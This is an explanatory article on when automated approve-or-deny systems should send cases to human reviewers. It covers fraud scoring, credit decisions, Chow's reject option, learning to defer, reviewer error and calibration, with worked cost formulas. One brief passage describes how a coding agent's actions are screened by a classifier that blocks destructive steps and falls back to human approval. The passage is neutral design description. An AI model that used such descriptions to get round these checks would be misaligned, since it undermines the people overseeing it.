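# Pricing human review in automated approve-or-deny systems

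## Approving, denying or asking a person

An automated approve-or-deny system is software that approves or refuses requests, usually within moments and without human supervision. Shops and banks use such systems for card payments, lenders for loan applications, and social platforms for posts that users have reported. A newer kind checks the commands that a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) proposes to carry out. Many of these systems can also hold a case and send it to a human reviewer, which is called either deferral or escalation.

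A human review prevents some mistakes, but it takes up somebody's time and makes the applicant wait. Whether to ask a person therefore depends on how the price of a review compares with the expected loss from approving or denying without one. Operators make this comparison at least implicitly, and the most common design lets them avoid writing it down.

### A risk score with two cut-offs

Card payments show the design most clearly. In *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe how online merchants, including Microsoft, handle purchases. A scoring engine computes a risk score from details of the order such as price, quantity and payment information. The system immediately rejects the few orders that break a fixed policy. For the rest, the merchant sets two score thresholds. The system approves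 orders below the lower threshold, rejects orders above the higher one, and sends those in between to a manual review team. Li and colleagues report that merchants and financial institutions widely use this method.

Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud product, can let a payment through, block it or send it to a person for review. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* lists a rule, since deprecated, that blocks payments at "highest" risk and another that sends payments at "elevated" risk to review. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, only some plans include the review queue. Without it, Radar lets elevated-risk payments through, as it does lower-risk ones.

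Lenders can do the same with a loan applicant's estimated probability of default, as Sousa and Cardoso (2018) explain in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*. They point out that a lender's historical records label past borrowers only as good or bad, never as cases a person should have reviewed. The lender can use these records to train a model to tell good borrowers from bad, but has to set the width of the middle band based on what mistakes and reviews cost.

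For a reported post, approving means leaving it up and denying means taking it down. A wrong approval might leave a threat in public view, and a wrong denial silences someone who broke no rule. Payment decisions have the same two kinds of error, but the losses from wrong decisions about posts are much harder to put in dollars.

Coding agents differ slightly from this pattern. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Under the newer default on several plans, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user directly. According to Anthropic's *Auto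 mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These limits act as a cut-off by setting how many blocks justify interrupting the user, though a count of blocks isn't a risk score. Users can also write their own allow, ask and deny rules, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains.

### What the terms mean

Suppose a wrong approval costs a payment system $100, a wrong denial $20 and a review $4. Let p be the probability that a case should be denied, which for a payment is the probability of fraud.

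*Error cost* is the loss from a wrong decision, here $100 for approving a fraudulent payment and $20 for denying an honest one. A payment with a 30% chance of fraud is probably honest, but if no reviewer is available, the system should deny it, because approving loses $30 on average and denying loses $14. Sousa and Cardoso explain more generally that when one error costs much more than the other, the decision boundary moves so that the more expensive error seldom happens.

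The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that go to reviewers, and *coverage* is the share the system decides by itself. If 600 of a day's 10,000 payments go to reviewers, the deferral rate is 6% and coverage is 94%. At $4 each, those reviews cost $2,400 a day.

That $4 is the *review cost*, which covers the reviewer's time, overheads and the harm done by delay. When there are too few reviewers, one more review slot has an additional value, called its *shadow price*. The *review price* is the sum of the two, and it is what a decision rule should charge for sending a case to a person. When there are plenty of reviewers, the shadow price is zero and the review price is $4.

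*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens. If about one in ten of the payments to which a model gives p = 0.10 prove fraudulent, the model is calibrated at that point. If three in ten do, approving such a payment loses $30 on average instead of $10, and a sensible rule will produce bad decisions from the model's probabilities. Sousa and Cardoso call estimating the probability of each class a harder problem than telling the classes apart, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, add that deep neural networks make it especially difficult. They also note that only the side of the cut-off matters. If the system acts automatically above 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate near the cut-offs but can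 be less accurate elsewhere.

### The price inside a cut-off

Suppose the operator of the payment system sets the cut-offs at 0.10 and 0.90. Although these cut-offs are symmetric, they imply two different prices for the same review, and neither matches its actual cost of $4. Approving a payment at the lower cut-off carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, an average loss of $10. The operator approves payments just below that point and reviews those just above it, and so behaves as if a review cost $10. Denying a payment at the upper cut-off carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $20, an average loss of $2, so there the operator behaves as if a review cost $2.

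The operator pays for this in both directions. The system approves payments at p = 0.08, accepting an expected loss of $8 to save a $4 review. It also spends $4 to review payments at p = 0.88 which it could have denied at an expected loss of $2.40. (This arithmetic supposes that reviewers never make mistakes. Fallible reviewers would change the figures, but a cut-off would still imply a price.)

A fixed cut-off also doesn't adjust when the risk behind a score changes. Li and colleagues give reasons why decisions from a risk score go wrong: fraudsters change their behaviour quickly, rejected orders never reveal whether they were fraudulent, and the bank's reversal of a fraudulent payment can arrive long after the sale. A score that meant a 10% chance of fraud in spring may mean something else by autumn. A uniform cut-off also treats cheap and expensive orders alike, even though the stakes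 differ. Li and colleagues compare the expected profit from approving, reviewing and rejecting each order, and include a labour cost for every manual review. Their field test on Microsoft transactions suggested a sizeable gain in profit, but their system also changed how it learned from recent data, so the gain can't all be credited to the explicit price on review.

In Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, a merchant chooses between "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue", and Radar manages the blocking threshold accordingly. In *Risk setting and risk controls*, Stripe recommends this over a threshold the merchant sets by hand. This is an improvement in one respect, because a merchant is more likely to know which of these it wants than what a particular risk score means. But the labels cover only the trade-off between fraud and lost sales, not a reviewer's time.

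### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow, an engineer, worked out how to assign an explicit loss to not answering in papers of 1957 and 1970, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The problem was to make machines read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, where poor printing can make one numeral look like another. In the 1957 paper, Chow gave the machine an extra output, "reject", and assigned a loss to every combination of true character and decision. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a misreading has the largest, and a rejection falls in between. The losses could be in dollars. They could also differ between mistakes, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Under this scheme, known as the *reject option*, the best machine picks whichever output has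 the lowest expected loss.

The 1970 paper is about the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Rejecting doubtful characters prevents errors, but it also rejects some characters that the machine would have read correctly, so preventing one error usually takes more than one rejection. The first rejections prevent the most errors, and each further reduction in errors takes more rejections. Chow showed that the right threshold is the cost of a rejection relative to the cost of an error. With only two possible answers and equal error costs, this gives the two-cut-off design. In an example from Charoenphakdee and colleagues, a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system answers only when one answer is more than 80% likely.

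Chow says little about human review. Rejected characters go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and in the simple version of the rule that handling has one fixed cost. Chow doesn't consider whether the inspector might also misread the character, or might be better with some characters than others. The rule also needs the true probabilities, and Sousa and Cardoso cite later work by Fumera and colleagues in which it performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

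*Selective classification* again left out the price of asking a person. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name for classification with a reject option and judged a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. An operator would set a limit, say 2% errors, and the system would answer as many cases as it could within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this "bounded-improvement" model with the cost-based one that descends from Chow.

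El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the theoretical case in which one of the rules a model can learn is always correct. A system can then guarantee that it makes no errors by answering only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the number of possible rules is finite, the share of cases it answers approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. With infinitely many rules, the system may have to leave every case unanswered to avoid errors, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed data for which this happens with linear classifiers.

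Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, made the approach practical for modern models. They objected that people often can't state the costs involved, such as the right charge when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. Their method ranks cases by a trained network's confidence, then uses a separate set of labelled examples to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors under a target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right 93.54% of the time when it had to answer every case. With a 1% error target, it still answered more than 78% of cases. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it answered almost 60% of cases, with a 99.9% probability that the correct label would be missing from its five best guesses in no more than 2% of those cases. The method needs confidence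 only to rank cases usefully, so poor calibration does less damage.

The error rate in these experiments counts all mistakes equally. In the payment example, 1,000 automatic decisions at a 2% error rate contain 20 mistakes, which cost $400 if they are all wrong denials and $2,000 if they are all wrong approvals. The calculation also excludes cases the system declines to answer, so the score is the same whether those cases go to an expert or are discarded.

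*Learning to defer* accounts for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) observe that somebody has to decide every case eventually, so what matters is the accuracy of model and person together. Suppose a model is unsure about a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma, and the doctor is even worse at spotting it. A reject rule sends the case to the doctor because the model is unsure, while a system that has learned to defer keeps it. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject rule is a special case of their approach, in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every example. Their formula can still include a separate charge for each deferral.

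In one experiment, Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. The "reviewer" was a second neural network with extra information. They flipped 30% of its answers on younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring system learned to send it fewer of the younger defendants' cases. At every deferral rate, this system beat one that deferred based only on its own uncertainty, and the best combinations beat both the model alone and the simulated reviewer alone. Two cut-offs on a score could not have done this, because the score doesn't show which group a defendant belongs to.

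No people reviewed cases in these experiments, so they show that the method can exploit a reviewer's uneven skill, but not how uneven real reviewers' skill is. Madras and colleagues also treat the reviewer as a fixed black box whose answer to a case doesn't depend on what else is in the queue. In the Microsoft data, however, Li and colleagues found that reviewers had a much harder time deciding accurately when the system sent them a mix with fewer frauds, because the patterns of fraud were harder to recognise.

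## Comparing the costs of the three options

Suppose, to begin with, that reviewers never make mistakes and that there are enough of them, so that a review costs $4 and nothing more. For a payment with probability p of being fraudulent, the expected costs are:

- 100p for approving, because the $100 loss happens only if the payment is fraudulent
- 20(1 − p) for denying, because the $20 loss happens only if the payment is honest
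- 4 for reviewing, whatever p is

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Approving is cheaper than reviewing when 100p < 4, or p < 0.04. Denying is cheaper than reviewing when 20(1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.80. Between these thresholds, reviewing is cheapest. Under this rule, no payment has an expected cost of more than $4, because a $4 review is always an option.

### What a review saves

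Without reviewers, the system should switch from approving to denying at the point where the two cost the same. Setting 100p equal to 20(1 − p) gives p = 1/6. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general threshold, D/(A + D), where A is the cost of a wrong approval and D is the cost of a wrong denial.

This two-way cut-off still matters when reviewers are available, because it determines how much a review saves. A system that denies only when fraud is more likely than not would approve the earlier payment at p = 0.30, at an expected loss of $30, so a $4 review appears to save $26. But denying the payment has an expected loss of only $14, so the review saves just $10 compared with denial. The operator could save the other $16 without a review by moving the cut-off.

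Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, report figures showing how much an operator can save by moving the cut-off, without any reviews. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. They measure costs in reviews, with a missed warm day costing the same as 100 reviews and a false alarm the same as 3. With a 50% cut-off and no reviews, the model's mistakes cost about 2.6 reviews a day. Moving the cut-off to suit these costs reduced this to 0.596, still with no reviews. The lowest-cost policy that used reviews cost 0.416 and sent 31% of days to a reviewer. The costs are illustrative and the simulated reviewer is always right, but an operator who compares a review system with a badly placed automatic cut-off will still credit reviewers with savings that come from moving the cut-off.

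### The most a review can be worth

A perfect reviewer prevents the loss that the cheaper automatic option would have caused. That loss rises with p as long as approving is cheaper and falls with p once denying is cheaper, so it peaks at the switch point of p = 1/6, where either option loses $16.67. A review that costs more than that is never worth buying, but at any lower price it is worth buying for some range of p.

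In general the ceiling is AD/(A + D), as Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, and Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, both set out. (Pietraszek calls this quantity the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half the harmonic mean.)

The most a review can be worth is always less than the smaller of the two error costs. If a wrong approval cost $10,000 instead of $100, this ceiling would rise only from $16.67 to $19.96, because the system can always deny the payment and lose at most $20. Raising the cost of one error mostly changes the point at which the system starts denying, so an expensive review is justified only when both errors are expensive.

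The lower cut-off is c/A and the upper one is 1 − c/D, where c is the price of a review, so the band between them narrows steadily as c rises. At $4 it runs from 0.04 to 0.80, at $10 from 0.10 to 0.50, and at $16 only from 0.16 to 0.20. (How many payments fall inside the band depends on how the scores are spread, which is a separate matter.)

A price below the ceiling doesn't guarantee a saving in practice. When Yu and colleagues lowered the cost of a missed warm day to 5 reviews, the ceiling was still almost 2 reviews, so reviews at a price of 1 should have lowered the total cost. But their reviewing policy cost 0.275 a day, compared with 0.268 without reviews. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes, so the extra cost probably came from imprecise estimates of which days the model would get wrong.

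### Chow's rule and the single confidence threshold

If both errors cost the same, we can use that cost as the unit, so that A = D = 1 and c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The cut-offs become c and 1 − c, so the system should follow Chow's rule and ask a person whenever the more likely answer has a probability below 1 − c.

With only two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so acting on it costs at most half as much as an error, on average. A review that costs more than that is a waste. Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives the limit for any number of answers. With n answers, the best guess is right at least one time in n, so the limit is 1 − 1/n of the cost of an error. For a machine that has to tell ten numerals apart, having a character inspected could be worth up to nine-tenths of the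 cost of an error.

Chow also defines c as the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, after subtracting from each whatever a correct reading may cost. If a correct reading costs 1 cent, a rejection 5 cents and an error 21 cents, then c is 4/20, or 0.2. With that threshold, every character the machine reads by itself has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, so its error rate on those characters can't exceed 20% and will usually be far lower.

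The rule is equivalent to asking two yes-or-no questions. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove this for equal error costs and train a separate classifier for each question, while Pietraszek answers both using two cut-offs on one score. For the payment system, the questions are whether p is above 0.04 and whether it is above 0.80. The system denies the payment if both answers are yes, approves it if both are no, and asks a person if only the first is yes.

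Chow's proof that the rule has the lowest expected cost requires all errors to have the same cost, all rejections to have the same cost, and all correct readings to have the same cost. Many systems nevertheless apply one confidence threshold to both approvals and denials when the errors have very different costs. The earlier cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.90, for example, amount to a confidence threshold of 90%. In the payment example, the system should be at least 96% confident before it approves but needs only 80% confidence to deny, so no single threshold suits both decisions. Raising the threshold to 96% would send even more near-certain frauds to reviewers. Lowering it to 80% would make the system approve a payment at p = 0.19 and lose $19 on average, although a review would cost $4 and denying the payment would lose $16.20 on average.

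The gap between the two confidence levels is even wider in the river example. Given the costs there, the model should act on a "safe" prediction only if the chance of error is below 1%, but it can act on a "too warm" prediction with a chance of error as high as 33%.

A 1% cut-off is harder to use than to derive, though. Yu and colleagues trained a separate estimator of the model's errors on 1,195 days of data and applied these cut-offs to it. The resulting policy reviewed 44% of days and cost 0.567 a day, more than a policy that relied on the model's own confidence. Near a cut-off of 1%, small mistakes in the estimated risk change many decisions, and 1,195 days contain few examples to learn from.

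### A reviewer who is sometimes wrong

Real reviewers approve some frauds and turn away some honest customers. If they get 5% of each group wrong, a review costs $4 plus 5% of the expected loss from a mistake, which is 4 + 0.05 × [100p + 20(1 − p)], or 5 + 4p.

Approving is cheaper than review when 100p is less than 5 + 4p, or when p is below about 0.052. Denying is cheaper than review when 20(1 − p) is less than 5 + 4p, or when p is above 0.625. The 5% error rate therefore narrows the review band from 0.04–0.80 to about 0.052–0.625, a reduction of about a quarter.

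| p | Approve | Deny | Review, never wrong | Review, wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2.00 | $19.60 | $4.00 | $5.08 |
| 0.05 | $5.00 | $19.00 | $4.00 | $5.20 |
| 0.30 | $30.00 | $14.00 | $4.00 | $6.20 |
| 0.70 | $70.00 | $6.00 | $4.00 | $7.80 |
| 0.90 | $90.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $8.60 |

Nearly all of the loss is at the top of the band. A payment at p = 0.70 is probably a fraud, so a reviewer's mistake on it will probably cost $100. Denying the payment outright removes that risk for an expected $6. At the bottom of the band, most payments are honest, and the reviewer's typical mistake costs only $20.

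For a reviewer with error rate e, the lower cut-off is (c + eD)/[(1 − e)A + eD] and the upper one is [(1 − e)D − c]/[(1 − e)D + eA]. The maximum value of a review is (1 − 2e) times what it would be with an error-free reviewer. With 5% errors that is $15 instead of $16.67, and with 50% errors it is zero, because the reviewer is no more accurate than a coin toss. At $4 a review, a reviewer who is wrong 38% of the time or more isn't worth consulting about any payment.

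These formulas use one error rate for both directions, and reviewers needn't be like that. Imagine one who never turns away an honest customer but misses a fifth of all frauds. A review by this person costs 4 + 20p, and the band runs from 0.05 to only 0.40. If the operator tested this reviewer on payments at p = 0.10, the reviewer would be right 98% of the time and look excellent. An operator therefore needs both error rates, because one accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of cases behind it. (The error rates may also change with the reviewer's workload, which the formulas ignore.)

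Yu and colleagues tested whether a policy does better when it accounts for the reviewer's error rate. With a simulated reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, a policy designed for a perfect reviewer sent 44% of days to review and cost 1.994 a day. A policy designed for 70% accuracy sent 36.8% of days to review and cost 1.563 a day. That was still far higher than the model's cost of 0.596 with a well-placed cut-off and no reviewer.

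The reason is that their rule compares only two options, keeping the model's prediction at the 50% cut-off and paying for a review. On a day with a 10% chance of being too warm, the model predicts "safe", and keeping that prediction costs 10 on average. Using the 70% reviewer costs 4.81, including mistakes, so the rule selects a review. But declaring the day too warm without a review would cost 2.70. A rule for fallible reviewers has to compare all three options, because the worse the reviewer is, the more often reversing the model's prediction is the best alternative to keeping it.

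### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Reviewers should be compared with the model on the cases the system defers to them. People usually compare the two on all cases, but the reviewer's skill has no effect on the cases the system decides by itself. According to Yu and colleagues, sending any fixed set of deferred cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy if and only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set.

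Suppose a model is right on 97% of 10,000 payments and makes 300 mistakes, 180 of them on the 600 payments that are hardest for it. It is right on only 70% of those 600. A reviewer who is right on 85% of them would make 90 mistakes, reducing the total from 300 to 210, even though 85% is well below the model's overall accuracy. But a reviewer who is right on 98% of ordinary payments might be right on only 65% of these, and would then make more mistakes than the model.

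Under this condition, the break-even accuracy for reviewers in the river task was 93.05%. The model was right 92.7% of the time without reviews. Combined accuracy fell to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time. These results match the prediction, but the match was almost guaranteed because the simulation flipped each reviewed answer at random with a fixed probability. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about human reviewers.

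The cost rule deferred the days on which a mistake would be expensive, even if it was unlikely. These weren't the days on which the model did worst, since the break-even point was slightly higher than the model's overall accuracy. An operator who uses such a rule therefore can't assume that the break-even point will be easy for the reviewer to beat.

Reviewing a set of deferred cases saves money if the price of a review plus the average loss per case from the reviewer's mistakes is less than the average loss per case from the model's. If all errors cost the same, the reviewer's accuracy on those cases has to exceed the model's by more than c, the price of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If errors have different costs, comparing accuracy isn't enough, because the more accurate of the two may be the more expensive.

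In a batch of 100 payments at p = 0.10, 10 are fraudulent. Approving them all is 90% accurate and loses $1,000. One reviewer catches 8 of the frauds but wrongly denies 15 honest payments, which makes them 83% accurate. The total cost is $900, including $400 for the reviews. Another reviewer never denies an honest payment but catches only 3 of the frauds. That reviewer is 93% accurate, but the total cost is $1,100. The operator should hire the first reviewer, who is less accurate but saves $200 compared with the second.

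### Costs that vary from case to case

Fixed values of A and D are a simplification, because a fraudulent payment of $1,000 does more damage than one of $50. In Elkan's example of a card payment of x dollars, approving a fraud loses x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The cost of an error is the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one, so A is x + 20 and D is 20 plus 2% of x.

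If a review costs $4 and is always correct, the system should use it when the probability of fraud, p, is high enough to make approval risky but low enough to make denial risky. For a $50 payment, wrongly approving costs $70 (A) and wrongly denying costs $21 (D), so the system should review when p is between about 0.057 and 0.81. For a $1,000 payment, A is $1,020 and D is $40, and the range is about 0.004 to 0.90. A 2% chance of fraud is therefore about a third of the minimum that justifies reviewing the small payment, but about five times the minimum for the large one.

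Lenders face the same problem. *Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2014) sets the cost of a wrong approval at 75% of the customer's credit line. The bank stands to lose €15,000 on a €20,000 line and €1,500 on a €2,000 line, so a review at a given price becomes worthwhile for the larger line at a tenth of the default probability required for the smaller one.

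Researchers compared a single cut-off with a rule that calculates the cheaper decision for each applicant, using two public sets of credit records. They measured savings relative to approving everyone or denying everyone, whichever cost less. The gain from the applicant-by-applicant rule varied a lot. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the rule raised savings from 48.6% to 49.4% on the first set and from 9.2% to 30.1% on the second, which came from a Brazilian lender. The experiment had no human reviewers, and the researchers had to estimate credit lines from incomes and assume typical interest rates. The results still suggest that calculating costs for each case is worthwhile, and that an operator should check how much it helps before building a system around it.

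The cost of a review can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) writes Chow's rule to allow for this. If a disputed payment needs $12 of a perfect reviewer's time instead of $4, the payment system should send it for review only when p is between 0.12 and 0.40. The paper also extends the rule to predictions of a quantity, such as the size of a loss. If the penalty for a wrong prediction is the square of the error, the system should ask a person whenever the variance of the outcome, given the information the system has, is greater than the cost of asking.

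A review may cost more for one kind of applicant than another, since delay harms an honest customer but not a thief. Hu works out the cut-offs for this general case, in which correct decisions, errors and reviews each have two costs, one for each kind of applicant. Suppose a perfect review costs $5 if the payment is honest and $3 if it is fraudulent. If p is the probability of fraud, the average cost is 5 − 2p and the band moves to between 0.049 and 0.83, so the change is small unless the delay does serious harm.

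### Mistakes in the accounting

With this many costs, it is easy to count one twice. Elkan's example is a well-known set of German credit records, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan calls these costs incoherent because refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, still uses this 5-to-1 ratio to show how to choose a cut-off.

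Elkan is right about the totals. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, its assets fall by 4. If it lends to four good customers, they rise by 4. The difference is 8, but the published costs give 6.

The objection doesn't change the decisions, however. The published figures measure each outcome against the best decision for that customer, which shifts the cost of every option for a given customer by the same amount. Lending is the better choice below a default probability of 1/6 under either way of counting. The $100 and $20 in the payment example are also avoidable losses, so they won't add up to the change in a merchant's bank balance.

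Mixing the two methods is the harmful mistake. If a merchant records a $20 profit for each honest payment it approves and also a $20 loss for each one it denies, the difference between approving and denying an honest payment becomes $40 instead of $20. The upper cut-off then moves from 0.80 to 0.90, and the merchant pays to review payments it should have denied without review.

### Whether the costs add up

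The rule treats each case separately. This is justified if reviewing one case changes the total cost by the same amount whatever happens to the others. Yu and colleagues assume this in their proof that a system with limited reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected savings.

Exceptions to this rule are easy to find. If a thief uses one stolen card for twenty payments, reviewing the first may settle the other nineteen. The first review is then worth much more than the rule implies, and a second review of the same card is worth almost nothing. A customer may forgive one wrong denial but leave after the third. A small lender may not treat a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000 if losing $1 million would close the business.

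Operators can correct some of this by including knock-on effects in the cost of a single case. Part of Elkan's $20 benefit for stopping a fraud, for example, represents later frauds that never happen. For refused loans, Correa Bahnsen and colleagues assume that the bank will lend the money to somebody else, and adjust the cost of refusing a good customer by what an average replacement would bring in or lose.

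This works when the knock-on effect is about the same no matter which other cases the system reviews. It fails for the stolen card, where the value of reviewing the second payment depends on whether the first was reviewed. The sensible fix there is to treat the card, rather than each payment, as the case.

### Whether an error has a price at all

A more basic objection, which Geifman and El-Yaniv also raised, is that nobody knows the costs. Hu argues that an operator may be able to put a cost on an error but generally not on a review, and that made-up figures add subjectivity to a method that should be objective. Pietraszek found in simulations that the assumed cost of leaving a case undecided strongly affected how many cases the system left undecided.

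Three proposed methods work without some or all of the costs. Pietraszek lets the operator limit either the share of undecided cases or the average cost of errors. Hu proposes choosing the cut-offs that maximize the information the system's decisions give about the true answers, which requires only data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets a separate limit for each class on the share of cases the system may leave undecided.

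Guan and colleagues' results show how badly a method can perform when error costs are poorly estimated. On a collection of shellfish records in which one class is rare, they ran Pietraszek's method with equal error costs and a 30% limit on undecided cases. It left 73% of the rare class undecided and identified only 26% of the rare cases it did decide. Their own method left 28% undecided and identified 83% of the rest. But when they set the cost of missing a rare case at twice that of a false alarm, Pietraszek's method identified 73%, so even a crude guess at the cost ratio recovered most of the difference.

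Hu's approach has a different weakness. It bases cut-offs on past payments, which can't show how much a mistake matters to a merchant. Two merchants with identical data would get identical cut-offs, even if one sold gift cards and the other sold jewellery.

The rule also needs less information than the objection assumes. Elkan notes that costs needn't be in money, and that multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision. The payment system would have the same cut-offs if its costs were 25, 5 and 1 instead of $100, $20 and $4. So the operator only has to decide how many reviews it would be worth doing to prevent one wrong approval, and how many to prevent one wrong denial. Cheng and colleagues think a cost is easier to supply than a target share of cases to leave undecided. That seems plausible when review takes up paid time, but less so when its main drawback is delay.

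An operator that refuses to say how bad each kind of error is still implies an answer when it sets its cut-offs. Suppose a social platform leaves up reported posts with less than a 2% chance of being a threat, takes down those above 95%, and sends the rest to reviewers. If the reviewers are reliable, these cut-offs imply that the platform would do up to 50 reviews to avoid leaving up one threat and up to 20 to avoid removing one harmless post. It is therefore treating one missed threat as equal to two and a half wrongful removals. People at the platform can debate that ratio more easily than they can debate the cut-offs themselves.

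Any platform that leaves up doubtful posts is treating one threat left in public view as equivalent to some finite number of reviews. If no number were enough, the lower cut-off would be zero, and the platform could automatically leave up only posts it was certain were harmless. If its reviewers ever made mistakes, it couldn't rely on them either, and would have to take down every post about which it had the slightest doubt.

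This reply shows that a ratio exists, but not that the operator has chosen a fair one. A merchant that turns away an honest customer may lose only the $20 assigned to a wrong denial, but the customer can lose much more, for example if they were buying a plane ticket to a funeral. Whether the rule counts the customer's loss depends on who sets D.

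## Estimating whether the model or the reviewer will be wrong

The payment system's cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.80 apply to the true probability of fraud, but the system only has a model's estimate of it. If reviewers make mistakes, the system also needs an estimate of how likely a reviewer is to be wrong about each payment. The system loses money when these estimates are bad, even if every cost in the rule is correct.

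### Why a good ranking isn't enough

A model can rank payments perfectly by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. For example, a fraud model that squares the true odds would turn odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance of fraud) into 1 to 81 (about 1.2%), and odds of 3 to 1 (75%) into 9 to 1 (90%). This model is overconfident because it pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1. But squaring the odds doesn't change the order of the payments, so the model would score the same as a calibrated model on a test of ranking.

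The squaring moves both cut-offs. A stated probability of 0.04 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.17, and a stated 0.80 to a true 0.67, so the system reviews payments with true probabilities between 0.17 and 0.67 instead of between 0.04 and 0.80. Just below the lower cut-off, it approves payments with an expected loss of almost $17 to avoid a $4 review. It even approves a few payments that it should deny if it had no reviewers, since denying costs less than approving once the true probability exceeds 1/6.

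Calibration matters less if the operator fixes the number of reviews instead of their price. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one that answers cases in order of how likely it is to be right. They show that recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scores does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes their order. An operator who asks for the 600 least certain payments will get the same 600 from the overconfident model as from a calibrated one, but an operator who asks for every payment worth a $4 review will get a different set from each.

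When the two kinds of error have different costs, calibration matters even if the number of reviews is fixed. Suppose one payment has a 10% chance of fraud and another has a 60% chance. The cheaper automatic decision has an expected loss of $10 for the first payment (approving it) and $8 for the second (denying it), so if only one review is available, it should go to the first. The overconfident model estimates the probabilities at 1.2% and 69%, which makes the expected losses $1.22 and $6.15, so the review goes to the second.

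Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid probabilities by training one classifier for each cut-off. But the price of a review is then part of the training, so the operator has to retrain when the price changes. With calibrated probabilities, the operator only has to move the cut-offs.

### Where the estimate can come from

The model's own confidence provides an estimate at no extra cost. It works well if the model is calibrated, but using it can be very expensive if not. In the river-temperature study by Yu and colleagues, Chow's rule cost 0.416 reviews a day when it used the main model's confidence, but 1.478 when it used the confidence of a model they deliberately made overconfident.

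The next step up is recalibration, in which the operator takes cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on and fits a curve from the stated probabilities to the observed frequencies. A common choice, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers. This is enough to fully correct the model that squares the odds.

Finding enough cases near the cut-offs is difficult. Among 500 payments with a true fraud rate of 4%, an operator should expect about 20 frauds, but chance could easily produce 12 or 28. The upper cut-off is harder still to check, because the operator never learns whether a payment the system denied was fraudulent. The operator can get around this by letting a small random sample of such payments through, or by having reviewers look at them, but both cost money.

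A third option is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. The second model can use signals other than confidence, so, unlike a recalibration curve, it can change the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that used richer signals like these meaningfully improved the ordering.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports a clear success for this approach. Wang had three language models answer numerical questions about company filings, then answer each question eight more times. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On one set of questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which answers were wrong.

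The usual measure for such a predictor is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Among confident answers, the probe had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best signal from the models' outputs managed 0.55 to 0.63. (A probe on an untrained network reached about 0.63 over all answers, just from surface features of the text, so some of this skill probably doesn't require access to a trained model's internals.)

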